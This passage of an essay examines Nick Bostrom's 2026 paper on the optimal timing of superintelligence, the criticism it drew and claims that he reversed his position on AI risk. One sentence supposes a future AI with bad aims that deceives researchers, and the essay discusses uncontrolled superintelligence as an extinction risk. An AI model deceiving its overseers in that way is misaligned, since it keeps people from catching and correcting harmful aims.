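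Bostrom also considers the case where nobody knows how risky the finished system is and researchers test it repeatedly. In this model a system with a 20% risk of catastrophe passes a test four times out of five, so researchers can use the tests to identify terrible systems but not to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Even such weak tests help, because people can launch sooner after a run of passes and later after a run of failures. Testing lengthens the average wait in four of his eight scenarios and shortens it in the rest. The analysis assumes that the people in charge will act on the test results.

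Medical progress could also change the timetable. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that ageing will slow by 90% within five years, even without AGI. It might then be best to launch in 50 years, because most people could expect to live that long. A LessWrong reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he admits that it could delay the launch considerably. The complaint is fair, because Bostrom's case for speed assumes that superintelligence is the only realistic way for most people now alive to escape ageing. Bostrom told another reader that medical progress on ageing has been slow so far, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which would be another reason to leave any pause as late as possible.

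Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need one. An exemption for national security could move the work into military projects with less oversight. Development could also shift to less careful companies or less cooperative states. And if chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, ending it may cause a sudden leap in AI capabilities that is more dangerous than steady progress would have been.

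In this list, Bostrom returns to his 2023 worry about a permafrost, this time describing a short moratorium that hardens into a "permaban". He thinks a tightly enforced international prohibition carries the greatest risk of permanent relinquishment, because it would leave nowhere for development to continue. The problem with loose enforcement is that only the states that refused to join or cheated would continue. He is more favorable to limited agreements. For example, if American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, both could suspend their large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check. He gives no probabilities for these failures, so the list is a reason to design a pause carefully, but it cannot show that going without one is safer. Bostrom writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

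### The case for a very long delay

More than two decades earlier, in *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) had considered delay mainly from the impersonal view. He estimated that each second of delay in colonising the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, could mean about 10^29 fewer human lives, counting minds run on computers. If only biological humans count, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives per second. These estimates seem to favour colonising as quickly as possible.

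Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, and any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades, so a delay would lose only a tiny part of the future, while extinction would lose all of it. He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

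The two moral views therefore recommend very different waits. If the risk starts at 50% and safety work cuts it by 10% a year, the person-affecting view favors launching after 9.4 years, when the risk is 18.6%. Another twenty years of work would reduce the risk to about 2.3%, but around four in ten of the people still alive would die in the meantime, so on this view the wait is too long. On the impersonal view, a cut of 16 percentage points would justify a delay of more than 160 million years, so the extra twenty years are clearly worthwhile. The main qualification is that other dangers during the wait must not cancel out the gain.

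*Astronomical Waste* also outlines the 2026 argument. In its fourth part, Bostrom considered the person-affecting view, first supposing that nobody then alive could live long enough to enjoy the resources of space. In that case, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each person, a great disaster but one comparable to poverty or disease. But he thought it unreasonable to assign less than about a 1% chance to breakthroughs that would let some of them live that long. He therefore wrote that a person-affecting utilitarian should emphasise speed, and weigh the risk that people die of old age against the risk that they die in a catastrophe. In 2026 he quantified this trade-off.

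### What people now alive care about

The sharpest criticism of the 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, concerned its moral starting point. In the comments on the paper, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that counting years of healthy life leaves out much of what ordinary people want, including happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end, and perhaps a world they understand. He added that the patient has no say in the surgery comparison, as if a social planner decided when to operate. He also expected people to quote the paper as vague support for acceleration despite its disclaimers.

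Bostrom replied that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, or as his view all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that it is worth working out what each part implies. He said concern for children favours a later launch, but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one. He said the wish for the world not to end belonged in an analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside. He accepted that people might misuse the paper, and said he has no particular talent for staying "on message".

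The reply about families works for children who are already alive, but not for the hope that those children will have children of their own or that humanity will continue, because love for one's parents does not offset those hopes. People alive today have these hopes, so an analysis presented as serving existing people needs a reason to leave them out.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made the same point more forcefully. He argued that the moral premise settles the answer in advance. If humanity should gamble almost anything on immortality for the present generation, and only AI can provide it, then of course humanity should gamble on AI. He called the view "sociopathic" and said that, by its logic, earlier generations should have risked everything on very slim chances of living forever. If they had lost, nobody alive now would exist, and on the person-affecting view our absence would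 not have counted as a loss.

Habryka also complained that Bostrom keeps stating conclusions without the assumption they depend on. In the paper's conclusion, for instance, Bostrom writes without qualification that the appropriate analogy for superintelligence is surgery, not Russian roulette. Bostrom answered that the assumption could hardly be more prominent, since the subtitle is "Mundane Considerations for Existing People". Habryka did not accept this, because existing people care about the future too. Habryka is right about the surgery sentence, which is true only under Bostrom's assumption, because a failed launch of superintelligence, unlike a death in surgery, would leave no one behind.

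Bostrom's other defence was that governments already spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. He noted that his earlier papers had worked out the impersonal view, which is even further from how governments behave, and asked whether Habryka would condemn those too. Another commenter supported him by citing falling birth rates and a survey in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out. He was confident that almost any politician would be horrified to learn that everyone had become infertile, even if everyone now alive could expect to be happy until they died.

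The premise does not fix everything, since the same moral view can give a wait of zero, nine years or several decades. But the results are sensitive to small departures from it. One reader reran the timing model and supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a 20% starting risk and 10% progress, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. People would still expect to live about 1,008 years on average instead of 1,120, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from 18.6% to about 6%. The sacrifice would be uneven, because nearly a quarter of those now alive would die before the launch. (The same reader found an error in Bostrom's table of waits. A 95% starting risk with 1% progress should give about 31.4 years, not 14.3.)

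In a note at the top of the LessWrong version, Bostrom advises readers not to dwell on the exact numbers and says that other important factors would affect the best date, all things considered. He had planned to work out the timing from the impersonal view as well, but he put that off to keep the paper from growing even longer and warns that it "might never get done".

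## Whether Bostrom changed position, and how commentators read it

People who say that Bostrom has become more optimistic could mean several things. He might think catastrophe is less likely than he used to, put a higher value on success, or want AI to arrive sooner. He might now give more moral weight to people alive today. Or he might have moved on to a more cheerful subject, which he could do even if he thought catastrophe had become more likely.

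In November 2026 Bostrom told the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that writing *Deep Utopia* reflected no change in his underlying views. People are poor judges of their own consistency, so his statements over the years are better evidence than his denial.

### How the story of a conversion began

The story that Bostrom changed his position goes back to an interview with Florence Read, which UnHerd (2023) published as a video on 10 November and also as text. Jordan Chase-Young posted a transcript of the last part on Twitter and wrote that Bostrom "regrets focusing on AI risk". The economist Tyler Cowen linked to the post with the words "Nick Bostrom no longer the Antichrist", a label that the investor Peter Thiel had given Bostrom. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected these reactions in *Bostrom Goes Unheard* (2023) and called Chase-Young's description "highly misleading".

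The claim that Bostrom regrets his focus on risk rests on the single word "Yeah". When Read asked whether he regretted it, he began his answer with "Yeah, because" and then gave reasons why the focus had been needed. For decades, he said, something like 10,000 people were building AI while perhaps five were thinking about how to control it. He said there was less need to add to "the sort of concern bucket" now that others had recognised the problem. The printed interview does not include the exchange.

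Mowshowitz took the "yeah" literally and was confused, since everything after it implied that Bostrom had been right to raise the alarm. He concluded that Bostrom regretted having focused exclusively on risk without mentioning that concern might overshoot. Bostrom does not say that in the transcript, and he had not focused exclusively on risk, since in both 2003 and 2014 he gave reasons for wanting superintelligence sooner. "Yeah" is also a common way to start talking. The safest reading is that Bostrom thought more warnings would do less good than before, which does not mean he thought the earlier ones were mistaken.

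The Daily Beast went further than Chase-Young and wrote that Bostrom had "done an about-face". Its headline, *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It*, is plural, but Bostrom is the only person the article presents as having changed his mind. The other two people it discusses, Yudkowsky and the technology critic Tristan Harris, appear as examples of continuing alarmism. The article also reports that Bostrom still thought there was too little concern about AI, and that he considered a ban less likely than AI turning against humanity. It calls this last judgment "ignorant of history", but the judgment is hard to reconcile with an about-face.

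A better reason to doubt the conversion is that people even more worried than Bostrom already held the view that made him sound like a convert, that a world without advanced AI would be tragic. Mowshowitz quotes Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works. In June 2022, more than a year before Bostrom's remark, Bensinger wrote that the institute's leaders thought never building AGI "would be the worst catastrophe in history".

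Bensinger did disagree with Bostrom about the chance of an overreaction. He thought underreaction was "hugely more likely, and hugely more costly". Mowshowitz mostly sided with Bensinger, and put the chance that humanity never builds AGI at more than 1% but, on some assumptions, less than 10%. He suspected that Bensinger thought AI development was much harder to stop than Bostrom did. He also suspected that Bostrom, as a philosopher used to thinking about permanent outcomes, was too quick to expect a ban to last.

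In the video, Bostrom said that if attitudes kept shifting for another three years as they had in the past year, the world would "pretty much be there" with a permanent ban. Those three years have now passed without a ban. His extrapolation was too simple, though he had called the outcome unlikely. He had definitely changed his view on one point, since he said a ban had become more likely than it was six or twelve months earlier. That was a change in his forecast of how people would react to AI, and it is weak evidence of how dangerous he thought AI was.

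### The estimate of danger

*Superintelligence* gives no probability of doom to compare with Bostrom's later views, but his concern at the time was clear. In The New Yorker's 2015 profile, he said of people who dismiss the problem, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?" In the 2023 video he said AI was "more dangerous than most people have realized", and Mowshowitz notes that Bostrom still expected a faster takeoff than most people did.

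Listeners have tried to work out from Bostrom's talks how likely he thinks doom is. One account has him saying in a lecture on *Superintelligence* that the risk was less than 50%. Another has him telling the podcaster Liv Boeree in early 2024 that his estimate had gone up. Both accounts are second-hand, and the first gives only an upper limit. If the second is right, the most common version of the conversion story, in which he became less worried, has the direction wrong.

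Bostrom does say that he now expects advanced AI sooner, and that the period in which AI is roughly human-like has lasted longer than he expected, which he thinks may help with alignment. By the reasoning of *Superintelligence*, the first change increases the danger and the second reduces it. An earlier arrival leaves less time to prepare, which in 2014 was his main reason for not wanting superintelligence very early. But a long period with AIs that people can talk to and study gives researchers something to practise on, and makes them more likely to catch an AI with bad aims while it is still poor at deception. Without knowing how much weight he gives to each change, readers can't tell whether his estimate of the danger has risen or fallen.

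A lower estimate of the risk would not show that Bostrom has abandoned his earlier argument. He described what would happen if someone built superintelligence without first solving the control problem, and that is less likely if thousands of people now work on the problem.

The 2026 paper gives little help here, because Bostrom assumes a range of risks instead of estimating one. The technology site Futurism describes him as arguing that advanced AI "may well" cause human extinction but is worth the risk. That description treats his calculation of how much risk would be acceptable as a forecast of the actual risk.

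### The value of success

The evidence that Bostrom always placed a high value on success is much better than the evidence about his estimate of the danger. According to Ough's *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Transhumanists want to use technology to radically improve human bodies and minds and to extend life. By 2001 Bostrom was studying existential risks, which worried him partly because they could prevent humanity from reaching such a future.

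Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which he repeated in the interview UnHerd published, covers a permanently worse future as well as extinction. If every really great future requires superintelligence, as he believes, then never building it counts as an existential catastrophe. His remark that never building it would be tragic follows from a definition he had used for two decades.

In The Register's *Meet the man who inspired Elon Musk's fear of the robot uprising* (2015), Bostrom said that he and his colleagues started from "a real fascination with all the cool stuff that technology can do", not from the idea that technology was undermining human dignity. He said this a year after *Superintelligence*, when his reputation for gloom was near its height.

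Ginevra Davis draws on some of this history in *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, her review of *Deep Utopia* for Arena Magazine. She calls Bostrom "techno-optimistic by disposition", although the headline implies a conversion. Her evidence predates his reputation for warning about AI and includes his support for abolishing ageing and his 2003 estimate of the lives lost to delay in colonising space. It shows that he has long placed an enormous value on success, but not that he favoured haste, since he concluded from the same estimate that reducing existential risk mattered far more.

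His recent statements are just as enthusiastic. In September 2025 Futurism reported him saying that "the goal is full unemployment" and that people in a successful future would "shudder in horror" at how everyone lived in 2025. In 2026 he told Steven Levy of WIRED, as quoted by Futurism, that he was a "fretful optimist" and very excited about the potential for improving human life.

Futurism presents this as a change from a period when Bostrom seemed to be turning into an AI doomer, and cites a warning he gave in 2019. By then *Superintelligence* was five years old, and he had been writing about the dangers of machine intelligence for almost two decades. His enthusiasm is at least as old as his warnings, so it cannot have replaced them.

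Even the word "fretful" has a precedent in *Superintelligence*. The book opens with a fable, which Ough retells, about sparrows who want to raise an owl to help them build their nests. Scronkfinkle, a one-eyed sparrow "with a fretful temperament", warns that the plan will ruin them unless they first try to learn how to tame owls. The others ignore him. He objects to raising an owl before they know how to tame it, and a tame owl might still be very useful.

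Bostrom's enthusiasm may even be more qualified in *Deep Utopia* than in his earlier work, where he mostly took for granted that a future with superintelligence could be wonderful. In 2024 he spent hundreds of pages on what people might lose in such a future, including nearly every practical reason for doing anything. He remained hopeful, but a reader who had never thought about deep redundancy could easily finish the book less keen on utopia.

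### The preferred pace

In 2003 Bostrom already wanted people to build superintelligence as soon as possible, though with great care, so he does not seem to have moved from caution to haste. Mowshowitz cites an old question-and-answer session in which Bostrom, asked whether we should build an AI, answered "not any time soon", though he favoured building it once people knew how to do so safely. In 2014 he thought that faster hardware was probably bad on the impersonal view and good on the person-affecting view. In 2026 he found that, under many assumptions, people now alive would do best to reach AGI quickly and then pause before using it widely.

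He has kept defending that pause, which is inconsistent with wanting AI as fast as possible. According to Shortform's *#2525*, a summary of his July 2026 conversation with the podcaster Joe Rogan, Bostrom said that a brief, deliberate slowdown just before superintelligence could make it vastly safer. In November 2026 he supported "pacing the frontier", meaning short safety pauses late in development.

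The timing of the caution has changed, however. In 2014 Bostrom hoped for more years of preparation before anyone could build superintelligence. In the 2026 model, the most valuable time comes after researchers have a finished system to examine, because he assumes that safety work then goes much faster. This may be the most important change in his practical advice. A plausible reason is that safety researchers have learned a great deal since 2014 by experimenting on real models. Back then, nobody had a system resembling the one they feared, so researchers could do little except theory.

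It is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from this assumption and how much from the moral standpoint. In 2014 Bostrom preferred more time on the impersonal view but already favoured speed on the person-affecting view, which is the basis of his 2026 advice to hurry. A fair comparison would need a new calculation from the impersonal view, which he has not published. On that view he might still recommend a late pause, but a far longer one, and see no reason to hurry beforehand.

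Bostrom's doubts about a pause are also a reason to be less confident in his advice to hurry beforehand. Shortform reports that he doubts whether voluntary slowdowns are feasible, because of commercial pressure and competition between the United States and China. If the pause never happens, those who hurried will have given up years of preparation and got little safety in return.

### Whose interests count

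Bostrom ends *Superintelligence* by stating humanity's moral priority from the impersonal view. Twelve years later, he wrote a long paper about what is best for people who already exist. Some readers wondered why he had changed his emphasis.

Bostrom had already considered the person-affecting view in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) and *Superintelligence*, and both times he concluded that it favours speed. In those works it was a short qualification to an argument about the whole future of humanity, whereas it takes up the entire 2026 analysis.

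Bostrom had reasons to argue from the person-affecting view that do not involve a change in his moral beliefs. He had already written about the impersonal view at length, and he was answering a book whose title warns that everyone will die. That title is about people now alive, so it was reasonable to ask whether a ban would serve them. He also says he does not endorse the person-affecting view as his considered opinion, and working out what follows from a premise is weak evidence that a philosopher believes it.

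But Bostrom's choice of premise affects what readers take from the paper. Futurism's summary says that AI is worth the risk because the upsides "could be so profound", and does not mention that the argument counts only the interests of existing people. On the impersonal view, the same upsides are a reason for more caution. A reader of the summary could easily think that Bostrom now considers humanity's future worth risking, when he left most of that future out of his calculation.

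A change in moral emphasis is the best reading of Bostrom's 2026 paper, but it does not explain *Deep Utopia*. There he asks what a good life would be like after superintelligence is successfully developed, and he does not need to decide whether future people count in choosing when to develop it.

### Why he changed the subject

Bostrom had changed subjects before, from human enhancement to AI, and nobody takes that to mean he had turned against enhancement. Ough writes that the Future of Humanity Institute's main concern in its early years was the ethics of human enhancement. The institute largely wound down that work in the early 2010s, as machine learning advanced and Bostrom began a book about catastrophic risks. The chapter on AI grew until it became the whole book, *Superintelligence*.

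His colleague Anders Sandberg described such moves as the institute's usual method. Its researchers would find a neglected topic, show that progress was possible, attract others to it, and then move on to "the next seedlings". By that standard, AI risk was ready to be left to others. Ough counts it, along with AI governance, among the institute's greatest successes. Bostrom gave much the same reason for moving on in his remark about the "concern bucket".

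The timing complicates this explanation slightly. In the 2023 video Bostrom said that public concern had risen sharply in "the last year or so". *Deep Utopia* appeared only a few months later, so he had almost certainly begun such a long book before the rise, and cannot have chosen its subject because the public had already heard the warning. But by then AI safety was an established research field, while life after success had received far less attention, and it was the kind of neglected subject the institute liked to study.

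Bloomberg's description of a 2026 podcast episode, *Nick Bostrom on What Happens if AI Solves All of Our Problems*, calls the subject of *Deep Utopia* "the other side of the AI coin", which is more accurate than most of the headlines about a conversion. By then, interviewers routinely asked whether Bostrom had changed his position. In July 2024, *Life in an AI Utopia (Robert Wright & Nick Bostrom)* (Wright, 2024) included an early segment of almost eight minutes titled "Has Nick flipped on AI doom?" before turning to life in a solved world.

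Commentators who focus on only part of what Bostrom says can mistake a change of subject for a change of position. Mowshowitz estimates that about 80% of the 2023 video, which UnHerd titled "How AI Will Lead to Tyranny", was about existential risk. The claims that Bostrom had reversed his position came from the remaining 20%.
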